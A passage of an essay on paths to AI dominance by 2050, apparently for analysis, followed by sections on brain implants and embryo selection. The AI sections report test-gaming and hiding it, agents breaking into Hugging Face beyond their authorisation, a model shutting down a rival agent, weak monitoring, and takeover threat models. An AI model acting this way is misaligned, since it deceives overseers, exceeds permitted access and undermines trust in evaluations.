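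The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to die out along with the communities that adopted them. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and passed ideas to one another, a harmful ideology could spread without healthy human followers.

Each remedy can make another part of the problem worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Giving that state the power to regulate AI-made culture would protect people from manipulation by companies but expose them to manipulation by the state.

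Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food and shelter. In the relative case, for example, the total income of human workers could double while the economy grew a hundredfold, and their share of the economy would fall from 60% to 1.2%. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to absolute disempowerment in which widespread use of AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford to live. Since no single system causes the harm, much of the remedy would have to come from managing how society uses AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

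In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička thinks the biggest upheaval may come from people's expectations of advanced AI, before the AI arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", and it resembles a bank run, where the belief that a bank will fail makes it fail. The votes against data centres in November fit his account well.

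Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat resistance, because companies and countries that hold back will lose ground to those that do not. Their argument implies that resistance also weakens with time. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer cannot replace the strikers. People would therefore have the most leverage before AI could replace them, when fewer of them would see a reason to use it. Jedlička's objection shows that the slide is not inevitable, but it does not show that the slide is unlikely.

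Retired people are harder for the theory to explain. Most of them do no paid work and many live partly on state pensions, yet politicians court them because they vote. So a group can apparently keep its influence after the economy stops needing its labour. But pensioners live among workers who are their children and who expect to grow old too, and an economy run by machines would have no such workers.

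### Willing succession

Some people think machines should inherit the world. Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" and looked forward to their outgrowing us. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in a 1994 article for *Scientific American* that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession to AI instead of resisting it.

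On this path, people first come to regard some machines as persons, then let them own property and hold office, and finally no longer reserve any important decisions for humans. Humans might live on in comfort, merge with the machines, or have fewer children.

The best argument for machines succeeding humans is that every generation hands the world to people with different values. A medieval bishop would be appalled by modern people, but few of us think our existence is a catastrophe. If we care about knowledge, humour and kindness, then a machine that has more of these than a human might be a better heir.

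But we already know that human children will feel pain and enjoy company, because they inherit the same kind of body and brain as ours. A machine might talk about joy without feeling any, and scientists have no agreed test for telling the difference. If we left everything to machines in the mistaken belief that they had feelings, they would not be able to enjoy it.

*Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI* rejects machine succession even if the machines do everything we ask. It argues that it matters who achieves something, as well as that it is achieved, and would count a world of superhuman agents as an existential catastrophe "in its own right". Many people would probably disagree, since patients who need a cure seldom mind who discovers it. Still, it is reasonable to value humans achieving things themselves, and people who lost that would not get it back just because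 a majority preferred machine rule.

Moravec imagined that taxes on robot industries would fund a long, comfortable retirement for humans. This would prevent poverty only if the machines kept paying once they had the power to stop. Consent is also a problem, because if a few companies or governments handed control to machines on everyone's behalf, the rest of humanity would experience it as a takeover.

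### Could very capable AI remain a tool?

The opposing view is that AI does not want anything, and that people will decide what to do with it however capable it becomes. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, argued in a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, "There Is No A.I.", that we should think of AI as a tool, not a creature. He sees a language model as a way of combining the writing of the many people it learned from. He thinks treating AI as a new kind of being hides those people and makes us worse at managing the technology.

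A stronger version of the tool view is a proposal about what to build. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each doing a limited job, with no single system pursuing long-term aims. *Against agents* advocates something similar, a superhuman intelligence with no will of its own, so that humans supply the aims.

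In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers cannot get a docile tool just by wishing for one. In early 2025, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem, and users reported that it hid what it had done. Nobody had asked it to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it happened because training rewards whatever cheating a model can get away with. They also expect systems to become more driven as companies train them to be more effective, since long tasks need more initiative than short ones.

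The cheating is good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody intended. It is weaker evidence of a lasting aim, because the cheating was directed at passing the current test, and there is no sign that the model had any goal beyond that. The commercial argument is more convincing. Customers will pay more for an AI that can run a project for a week than for one that needs instructions every five minutes, so a company that built only Drexler's services would probably lose business.

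A machine can defeat people without wanting to, as Deep Blue did when it beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Even if the tool view is right, it rebuts only the takeover argument. In the gradual path, every machine may do exactly what its owner asks, and people lose influence because the owners no longer need them to do the work.

### What 2026 shows

During 2026 OpenAI disclosed several incidents in which its agents went beyond what people had authorised. The most serious was the July break-in at Hugging Face. The facts are fairly clear, but people disagree about what the agents were trying to achieve.

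According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents had been trying to get the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, which investigated separately in August, thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored, so both accounts describe agents seeking a score. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers claim no special knowledge of AI, found little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition, but added that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Riemer and Peter blamed OpenAI's security governance, The Week reported, and warned of "anthropomorphic seduction", the temptation to see a mind behind intelligent-sounding text.

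Christiano said that in these events the agents followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that they did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take full control.

These readings conflict less than they appear to. Poor security explains how the agents were able to get out, but not why they tried. They had a goal by the behavioural test, because they found ways around obstacles to the result, and they pursued it where OpenAI would have wanted them to stop. But nobody has shown that they wanted power for anything beyond the evaluation.

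A system that seeks high scores instead of having goals could still be harmful, because it has a reason to interfere with whoever does the scoring, and it still has that reason as it becomes more capable. According to Christiano and Wiblin, models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

Anthropic has had similar trouble deciding how to describe its own models. According to a list of criticisms that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of "misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, then retreated from the letter. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, including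 how the agents' "motives" arose in training. That would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about the word "want".

In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that goes against what people intend, from "very low" to "low". @IT's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese trade report, described one of the experiments behind the change. Several copies of Claude shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. The experiment shows a current model removing a competitor because that helped with its task, as we would expect from Omohundro's argument. Anthropic had designed the conditions to bring out bad behaviour, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

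Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless argued that catastrophe was unlikely, because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed in October that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because safeguards or training had made them safe. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence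 suggested.

The October review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. In November METR had much better access for its review of the risks from automated research, and again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs. If that dependence biased METR, it would presumably make the reviews too kind, so METR's criticisms of Anthropic deserve more weight than its reassurances.

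The July models' safety came mostly from their limited abilities rather than from the good goals people had hoped would provide it. That safety will not last if their successors' abilities keep growing, and METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

### What each path would need by 2050

A takeover would take the least time, because the decisive part could be over in months. For one to happen by 2050, companies would have to build AI that can outmanoeuvre governments, give it an ambitious goal by mistake, and fail to notice before it acted. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI, strictly defined, only about a 40% chance of arriving by then, and a takeover might require considerably more than AGI. The AI would also need many robots or many obedient humans to keep its computers running afterwards. If it killed or drove away the people who maintain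 power stations and chip factories before robots could replace them, it would soon stop working.

The gradual path has no decisive moment, which makes its timing harder to judge. Suppose it is complete when workers receive 5% of national income instead of 60%. Their share would have to fall by about a tenth every year to reach that level by 2050, after barely moving for a century. That could happen only if AI and robots became able to do nearly all work by the 2030s or early 2040s and companies adopted them much faster than factories adopted electricity. Governments would also have to let people's political influence decline along with their wages, and voters would have many elections to object. A partial loss of influence by 2050 seems much more likely than a complete one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to watch for it, such as measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour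 and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

Succession looks the least likely to be complete by around 2050. Parliaments in nearly every country would have to give machines legal rights that no country gives them now, and any country that refused would remain under human rule. Supporters could not wait for a more sympathetic generation, because everyone who will be over 24 in 2050 is already alive, so they would have to persuade most of the people now living to give up control.

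The paths could also combine. An AI that people had already put in charge of power grids, armies and banks would need to seize much less than one that started with a single email account.

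## Brain implants and the plan to merge with machines

One proposed defence against machine dominance is to connect human brains to computers. Warwick recommended it in the 1990s, Elon Musk founded the company Neuralink in 2016 partly to achieve it, and Sam Altman has since co-founded a rival called Merge Labs. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the goal as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

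Merging with machines would need a link that carries information both ways. Engineers can now read enough from the brain to let a paralysed man hold a conversation, but they can write very little to it.

### How an implant reads the brain

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. An electrode close to a neuron picks up a small change in voltage each time the neuron fires, and a computer program then has to interpret the firing.

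Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe the best-documented example. Their volunteer is a man in his forties with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and few people could understand his speech. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, in the part of his cortex that controls the muscles of speech. The system then works in five steps:

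1. The man tries to say a sentence. His muscles no longer obey properly, but the neurons that direct them still fire.
2. The equipment samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. Every 20 milliseconds it records how often nearby neurons fired and how strong the signal was.
3. A neural network converts these measurements into probabilities for the 39 basic sounds of American English.
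4. Language software finds the likeliest sequence of words, from a vocabulary of 125,000.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic version of the man's old voice can read them aloud.

The network learned from examples in which the man tried to say sentences the researchers had chosen, so they knew which sounds went with which patterns of firing. It keeps adjusting as he uses it, because the signals drift from day to day. Moving a cursor works in much the same way. He imagines moving his hand, and the program learns which pattern goes with which direction.

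He used the system for more than 3,800 hours, mostly without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. He had managed fewer than seven words a minute with a head-controlled mouse or an expert interpreter.

In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99% of the words right. In ordinary conversation, his sentences averaged about 11 words, so at 99% accuracy roughly nine in ten should have been perfect, but only 53% were. Most of the others were nearly right, and he judged strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as a mistake. He had also switched to mouthing words silently, which was faster and less tiring but lowered the system's accuracy in tests to 96.5%.

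These results come from one man. Wires run through his skin to a cart full of computers, and his carers spend about 20 minutes a day setting up the system. But it works outside a laboratory.

### Why writing is harder than reading

A program that reads the brain can be useful even if it makes mistakes, because the user sees the wrong word and corrects it. Researchers can also train the program on thousands of examples for which they know the right answer.

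An electrode that writes to the brain sends a current into the tissue, which excites nearby neurons whether or not they belong to the pattern engineers want. Nobody knows what pattern would give someone a particular fact or idea. It presumably differs from one brain to the next, since people store what they learn in connections shaped by their own experience.

Implants can send simple signals into the nervous system. Warwick learned to recognise pulses in his arm, doctors use stimulation to control epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and researchers have improved a paralysed man's control of a robotic arm by stimulating his brain to give him a sense of touch.

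The problem is larger for vision, because about a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. For decades, engineers tried to replace lost signals by stimulating cells in the retina with a grid of electrodes. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, noted that all the patients remained legally blind and that the main companies had gone out of business. They thought a computer that describes the scene aloud would be more useful for most blind people. A newer kind of retinal implant has since done better, letting many patients in a 2025 trial read letters again.

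Skills would be harder still. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, considers copying a pianist's brain activity into somebody else. The copied pattern would not suit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, because the pianist's brain had spent years adapting to a different body. Stimulation might help people learn faster, but they would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether engineers could write facts into a brain directly.

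### The implants of late 2026

Designers face a trade-off between clear signals and safe surgery. Electrodes inside the cortex pick up signals from individual neurons, but surgeons have to open the skull to insert them.

Neuralink accepts that risk. A surgeon removes a circular piece of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the cortex. The implant is wireless. More than 30 people have received one, and in November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to start a pivotal trial in patients with ALS, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Companies normally rely on a pivotal trial when they ask for permission to sell a device.

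Neuralink's threads were unreliable at first. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported that only 10–15% of the electrodes kept working in the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, after some threads pulled out of place, and that 39% worked in the second. Neuralink says that it changed its methods, that signals improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that it has recorded no serious harm caused by the device. These claims come from the company's own publications, as summarised in *Neuralink* by the French fan magazine Tesla Mag.

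Even if the safety claim is right, it covers few people, since Neuralink had only 21 participants in January 2026. If none of them suffers serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as 13%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Someone who cannot move or speak might reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a healthy person who wants a better memory probably should not.

Paradromics, an American company, also puts electrodes in the cortex. Its device has 421 of them, and an inserter drives them all into the brain within a second. The team first tested the device in a person during epilepsy surgery, putting it in and taking it out within ten minutes.

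Synchron avoids open brain surgery by threading its device through a blood vessel. It had implanted the device in about ten people by 2025. The vessel wall keeps the electrodes away from individual neurons, so the signals are much coarser.

China was the first country to let a company sell an implant of this kind. Its regulator approved NEO, made by Neuracle Technology, in March 2026, and a Shanghai hospital gave the first commercial patient his implant on 13 July, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026). NEO is the size of a coin and sits outside the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. It controls an air-powered glove that closes a paralysed hand. The state outlet People's Daily Online reported in *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use* that all the trial patients improved their grip to some degree.

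That trial record is thin, since Neuracle had tested the product on only 36 patients. Liberal.gr's *Κίνα*, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that NEO has fewer channels than its rivals and is restricted to people who can still partly move their upper arms. *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that another Chinese company, NeuroXess, is developing a flexible implant that goes under the dura and in July won a place in a fast-track review.

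Merge Labs, which raised $252 million, partly from OpenAI, hopes to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without implants in brain tissue. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reported that the company wrote in a blog post that it was thinking "in decades rather than years".

Implants can last for years. In the man with ALS, more than 90% of the electrodes on each array could still detect neurons firing after 19 months. Another person with ALS used a simpler implant at home for about seven years without major technical failures, according to the review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*. But a healthy 30-year-old would need an implant to last for fifty years or accept several operations.

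### Has anyone exceeded the normal range?

All these devices are meant to restore lost abilities. The speech implant changed one man's life, but its 56 words a minute is about a third of the speed of ordinary conversation, which is about 160.

Brain implants have come closest to enhancing human ability in cursor control. Neuralink reports that able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy, and that a participant called Nick exceeded 10 in his first week. That is remarkable for someone who is paralysed, but many able-bodied people also beat the average, so he remains within the normal human range.

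Warwick's ultrasonic cap gave him a new sense but did not improve his thinking. Researchers have modestly improved recall in some epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes in place for treatment, by stimulating their brains at well-chosen moments. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may only have partly restored what these patients had lost. Nobody has shown that an implant can raise a healthy person's memory or reasoning above the normal range.

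### The bandwidth argument

Musk defends enhancement by arguing that people think quickly but communicate slowly. He has said we have "a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that a faster link would let humans live in symbiosis with AI.

To test this, we need to measure how much information people produce. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, so a choice among 1,024 carries ten. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in activities as different as playing Tetris and memorising packs of cards.

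Speech may be faster. Coupé and colleagues measured about 39 bits per second across 17 languages in 2019, and Zheng and Meister include that figure in their list. But Zheng and Meister's own method, which counts one bit per character, gives 13 bits per second for English at 160 words a minute. The figures differ mainly because Coupé's team estimated the information in each syllable from only the syllable before it, whereas one bit per character also allows for what listeners can guess from the rest of the sentence. Which figure is right hardly matters for comparing people with computers.

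A typical American home downloads data at about 262 million bits per second, and high-definition video needs about 5 million, according to Zimmer (2024). The table shows how long each link would take to send a 100,000-word book at one bit per character.

| Link | Bits per second | Time to send a book |
|---|---|---|
| Speech implant, 56 words a minute | 4.7 | 30 hours |
| Fast typing | 10 | 14 hours |
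| English speech, 160 words a minute | 13 | 10 hours |
| Paradromics implant, in tests without human users | 200 | 42 minutes |
| High-definition video stream | 5 million | 0.1 seconds |
| American home internet | 262 million | 0.002 seconds |

Two computers can therefore share what they have learned millions of times faster than two people can. Musk is right that this gap is enormous, but a better connection would not necessarily close it.

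Nick Bostrom made the main objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He pointed out that the eyes already send the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and that the brain has a large region devoted to interpreting them. More data would do little for our thinking unless someone also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it. He also doubted that healthy people would risk surgery for benefits they could get from a screen.

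Blindfolded speedcubing gives Bostrom some support. A champion studies a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion takes in about 65 bits, or 12 per second. That is close to the rate for typing, even though the hands do very little while the champion studies the cube. If slow fingers were the problem, people should be able to absorb the arrangement far faster than they can carry out the solution.

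Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would communicate through an implant at about ten bits per second, and suggested that he use a telephone instead. Results so far fit that prediction. Paradromics' *Think Fast* advertises more than 200 bits per second, but that figure comes from pre-clinical tests of how much information the hardware can carry, so it does not show that a person could make 200 bits' worth of choices every second.

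One reply is that ten bits per second leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that unconscious ones such as walking could show much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). For movement, Paradromics estimates that describing the positions of 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions for each group, takes about 465 bits per second.

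This argument supports richer implants for people who need to control a robotic limb smoothly, but it gives little reason to think implants would speed up thought. Jiang explains that someone turning a Rubik's cube makes a few decisions a second, and the spinal cord, trained habits and the feel of the cube take care of the rest. Even an implant that captured every finger movement would be limited by how fast the person makes those decisions.

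People may have a faster stream of thoughts that never reaches the mouth or hands. Jiang accepts that nobody has measured such a stream or ruled it out. Programs can already decode some imagined speech, but people imagine many things they don't want to say. A user would therefore have to consciously confirm which words to send, and that would probably be slow.

AI could also make each bit a person sends to a computer accomplish more. If a program can predict what you want, a single word might start an hour of work by the program. Anyone with a keyboard can already get this benefit without an implant.

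Meister told Scientific American that the gap would matter less if people could have a thousand thoughts at once, each at ten bits per second, and that nobody knows why they can't. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador added that this speed limit may be impossible to overcome with any amount of neural engineering. If they are right, making people think much faster would require doing what Kurzweil proposes and expanding the system that does the thinking, as well as connecting it to a device.

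### Nanobots in the neocortex

Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s microscopic robots, or nanobots, will enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels, without surgery. He expects them to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, to artificial layers running on computers in the cloud. He compares this to the growth of the neocortex in our ancestors, which made language and science possible.

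Adding artificial layers to the brain is a better idea than just giving it a faster connection to a computer, because it answers Bostrom's objection. The brain would not have to interpret large amounts of data if the new layers did so and returned only the results. But the artificial layers would have to work so closely with the natural ones that their output felt like the person's own thinking rather than answers from a chatbot.

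The internet connection is the easiest of the proposal's requirements. Suppose the nanobots connected to 100 million neurons, less than 1% of those in the neocortex. Zheng and Meister estimate that a neuron in the cortex transmits about ten bits per second, so the total would be about a billion bits per second, only about four times the speed of a typical American home connection.

The devices are much further away. Each must be small enough to pass through a capillary, which is barely wide enough for a red blood cell. It must also get close enough to a neuron to read and stimulate it, draw power, communicate through bone and tissue, and do this for years without blocking a vessel or provoking the immune system. Even if each device were safe 99.9999% of the time, 100 million devices would still cause about a hundred accidents.

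In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported attaching microscopic chips to immune cells, which carried them through the blood of mice to an inflamed part of the brain, where the chips could stimulate nearby neurons. This looks like a first step toward Kurzweil's idea of reaching the brain through the blood, and it makes the idea seem less fanciful. But the chips did not read thoughts or exchange information with a computer, and nobody has tried them in people.

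Existing brain implants are far short of what the plan requires. A research implant had about 100 electrodes in 2006, and Neuralink's had 1,024 in 2024, a tenfold increase in 18 years. Getting from a thousand to 100 million requires five more tenfold increases, which would take 90 years at that pace. Two devices are weak evidence of a trend, and nanobots would work differently from wired implants. But Kurzweil usually argues that steady exponential progress will bring about what he predicts, and at this pace that would not happen until the next century.

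Adding more wires may not be the answer, because each one displaces brain tissue. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes an alternative that Neuralink patented in November. Surgeons would lay lab-grown neurons on the surface of the brain. The neurons would grow into it, and the device would communicate with them using light. Living cells could make far more connections than electrodes do. But the patent doesn't show that the method works, and surgeons would still have to open the skull.

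The largest obstacle is that, even with perfect nanobots, engineers wouldn't know what signals to send to each of 100 million neurons to make an artificial layer part of someone's thinking. An adaptive program might learn this by trial and error, as the speech decoder did, and the brain would probably adapt to the program too. But nobody has yet extended even a small part of an animal's reasoning this way. Kurzweil's date looks far too early, since the 2030s begin in just over three years.

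### When could healthy people have them?

Neuralink's history is the best guide to how long an implant takes to reach the market. The company started in 2016 and operated on its first patient in January 2024. Its pivotal trial will follow patients for 24 months, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If Neuralink recruits patients during 2027 and regulators need a year to decide, it could begin selling the implant in about 2030 or 2031, roughly fifteen years after the company started.

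Neuralink hopes to implant healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*. The company's forecasts warrant caution, because Musk predicted at least four times from 2019 onwards that human trials were about to start, but Neuralink did not ask the FDA for permission until early 2022. The agency refused at first. Geeki's *FDA dă undă verde pentru testarea Neuralink pe oameni* reports that the FDA's concerns included the battery, wires that might migrate through the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device safely.

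Regulators will presumably want much stronger evidence of safety for healthy people than for patients. To be 95% confident that the risk of serious harm is below one in a thousand, researchers would need to see no serious harm in about 3,000 people. If the number of Neuralink's users doubled every year from 30 in 2026, it would pass 3,000 in 2033. Musk plans high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery, which might make such growth possible. A healthy person might therefore be able to buy an implant for controlling a computer by the late 2030s, though the benefit to someone who can already use their hands is unclear.

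An implant that improves thinking would take longer because it hasn't been invented yet. Suppose a laboratory shows in 2035 that an implant can improve memory, and a company starts developing it that year. At Neuralink's pace, doctors could offer it to patients in about 2050. AI might halve the eight years of engineering that came before Neuralink's first operation, but patients would still have to live with the implant for a couple of years before anyone knew how safe it was. With the engineering time halved, doctors could offer it to patients in about 2046, but trials in healthy people would still have to follow.

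Then people would need to have the operation. If "common" means one adult in ten, the United States alone would need about 27 million implants, and surgeons would have to fit more than 7,000 a day to finish in ten years.

A few thousand healthy people having some form of mental enhancement by 2050 seems realistic, especially if some countries allow it before others do. Common use seems unrealistic unless the device needs no surgery. A headset that used ultrasound to improve memory could spread as quickly as earphones did, but Merge Labs has not shown that this is possible.

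Much more capable AI might also work out how the brain encodes information in the 2030s and design devices that human engineers could not. This is probably the best hope for merging by 2050, but it requires machines to surpass us at neuroscience before we can merge with them.

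## Genetic enhancement and brain emulation

Two other routes could lead from human minds to greater-than-human ones without putting electrodes into healthy people. Parents could use genetic technology to have more intelligent children, or engineers could copy a brain into a computer and run it. Companies already sell genetic technology for this purpose, but the gains are small and the children need decades to grow up. Brain emulation could transform the economy, but nobody has fully emulated even a worm.

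### Choosing between embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each one, read its DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of a very large number of genetic variants.

Researchers build a score for intelligence by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their results on a reasoning test. At each place where DNA commonly varies, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a particular variant. If people with an extra copy average 0.05 IQ points more, each copy adds 0.05 to the score. Most of these small effects cancel out, but siblings' totals still differ because each child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA.

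The expected gain from implanting the embryo with the highest score is

gain = i × r × s

where i is the average advantage of the best of n embryos, in standard deviations, r is the correlation between score and intelligence among siblings, and s is the standard deviation of intelligence among siblings. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population but only about 11 among siblings. If r is 0.25, the gain is 1.54 × 0.25 × 11, or about 4 IQ points.

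The correlation has to come from comparing siblings because parents provide a home as well as genes. In Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*, a geneticist objects that the home's influence "almost certainly grossly inflated" the scores' predictive power. This is a good objection to comparisons between strangers, but siblings mostly grow up in the same home, so comparing them removes much of the problem.

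The American company Nucleus Genomics announced a new intelligence score in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company says the score accounts for about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings, which means a correlation of about 0.44. With that correlation, the formula gives a gain of a little over 7 points for ten embryos, and the company also reports about 7 in its white paper. Its advertised figure of 14 points is the gap between the best and worst embryos in a batch of ten. The 7-point figure is the relevant one because parents who chose without a score would get an average embryo.

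Even this is about double what scientists thought possible a few years ago. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated a gain of about 3 points with ten embryos. Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) arrived at 11.5 points by assuming, in effect, that a score could perfectly measure the genetic differences between embryos. It took these differences to have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The table applies the formula to all three cases.

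| Embryos | r = 0.25 | r = 0.44 | Perfect genetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 12.1 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.9 | 15.7 | 24.3 |

Each extra embryo helps less than the last. Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only about 5 points with the best current score, and no woman can safely produce a hundred eggs in one treatment.

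Nucleus's correlation includes an adjustment for the unreliability of the test, which has only 13 questions. The adjustment is reasonable, since genes affect a person's ability rather than their luck on the day. Without it, the gain from ten embryos would be just under 6 points. The company tested the score only on siblings of European ancestry, and such scores generally predict less well for people of other ancestries.

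Real patients would gain less than the table suggests. They typically have about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that the best score then available could add about 3 points with ten embryos. When he allowed for the losses in two groups of real IVF patients, his estimate fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points. Similar losses would reduce today's 7 points to between 1 and 1.5, although younger couples would do better.

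The week before Nucleus launched its score, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Choosing embryos by score could still raise intelligence on average without reliably identifying the smartest one. If the score had a correlation of 0.44 with intelligence, the higher-scoring of two embryos would be the more intelligent about 65% of the time.

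The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening at all. According to City News Service's *Super babies?*, the oldest known children from such screening were a little over five in 2025, so nobody has checked the predictions against their intelligence as adults.

A gain of 7 IQ points would take an average person to about the 68th percentile. It would matter more at the top of the range, making an IQ above 145 about four times as likely. But only about one American baby in forty is conceived through IVF, so if all of them gained 7 points, the number of Americans born each year with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 8%. Average IQ scores have already risen across the population without causing a singularity. *SRG 4*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, notes that they rose by about 3 points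 a decade for much of the twentieth century.

### Several generations in a laboratory

Carl Shulman proposed a much more powerful method in 2009, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. A laboratory would choose the best embryos from a large batch, take stem cells from them and turn those cells into eggs and sperm. It would combine these to make new embryos and choose again. Interweave Consulting's *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that the new eggs and sperm might mature in six months or less. Ten generations would then take about five years instead of 250.

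Shulman and Bostrom put the gain at up to 65 IQ points after five rounds of selection and up to 130 after ten, though diminishing returns would make the true figures lower. An IQ of 230 has no clear meaning, because the scale compares people with one another and nobody scores that high. Researchers have also measured the variants' effects only in ordinary people, and those effects might not keep adding up so far outside the normal range. But selection can take a trait well beyond where it began, as farmers have shown by breeding chickens that grow several times heavier than those of the 1950s. Many of those chickens have weak legs and hearts, so trying the same with children would carry a serious risk of harm.

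The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Scientists have done it in mice and raised pups from the eggs, but nobody has reported a human baby born this way. City News Service reports that Conception, a company backed by Sam Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs. Success would also help ordinary selection by giving each couple hundreds of embryos. British law currently allows clinics to use only eggs and sperm from people's ovaries and testes. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that the laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, which would put many parents off.

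### Editing genes

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA instead of choosing between embryos. One of its main attractions is that it can work on a single embryo, according to *Embryo editing for intelligence*, a set of notes that its author has since abandoned as obsolete.

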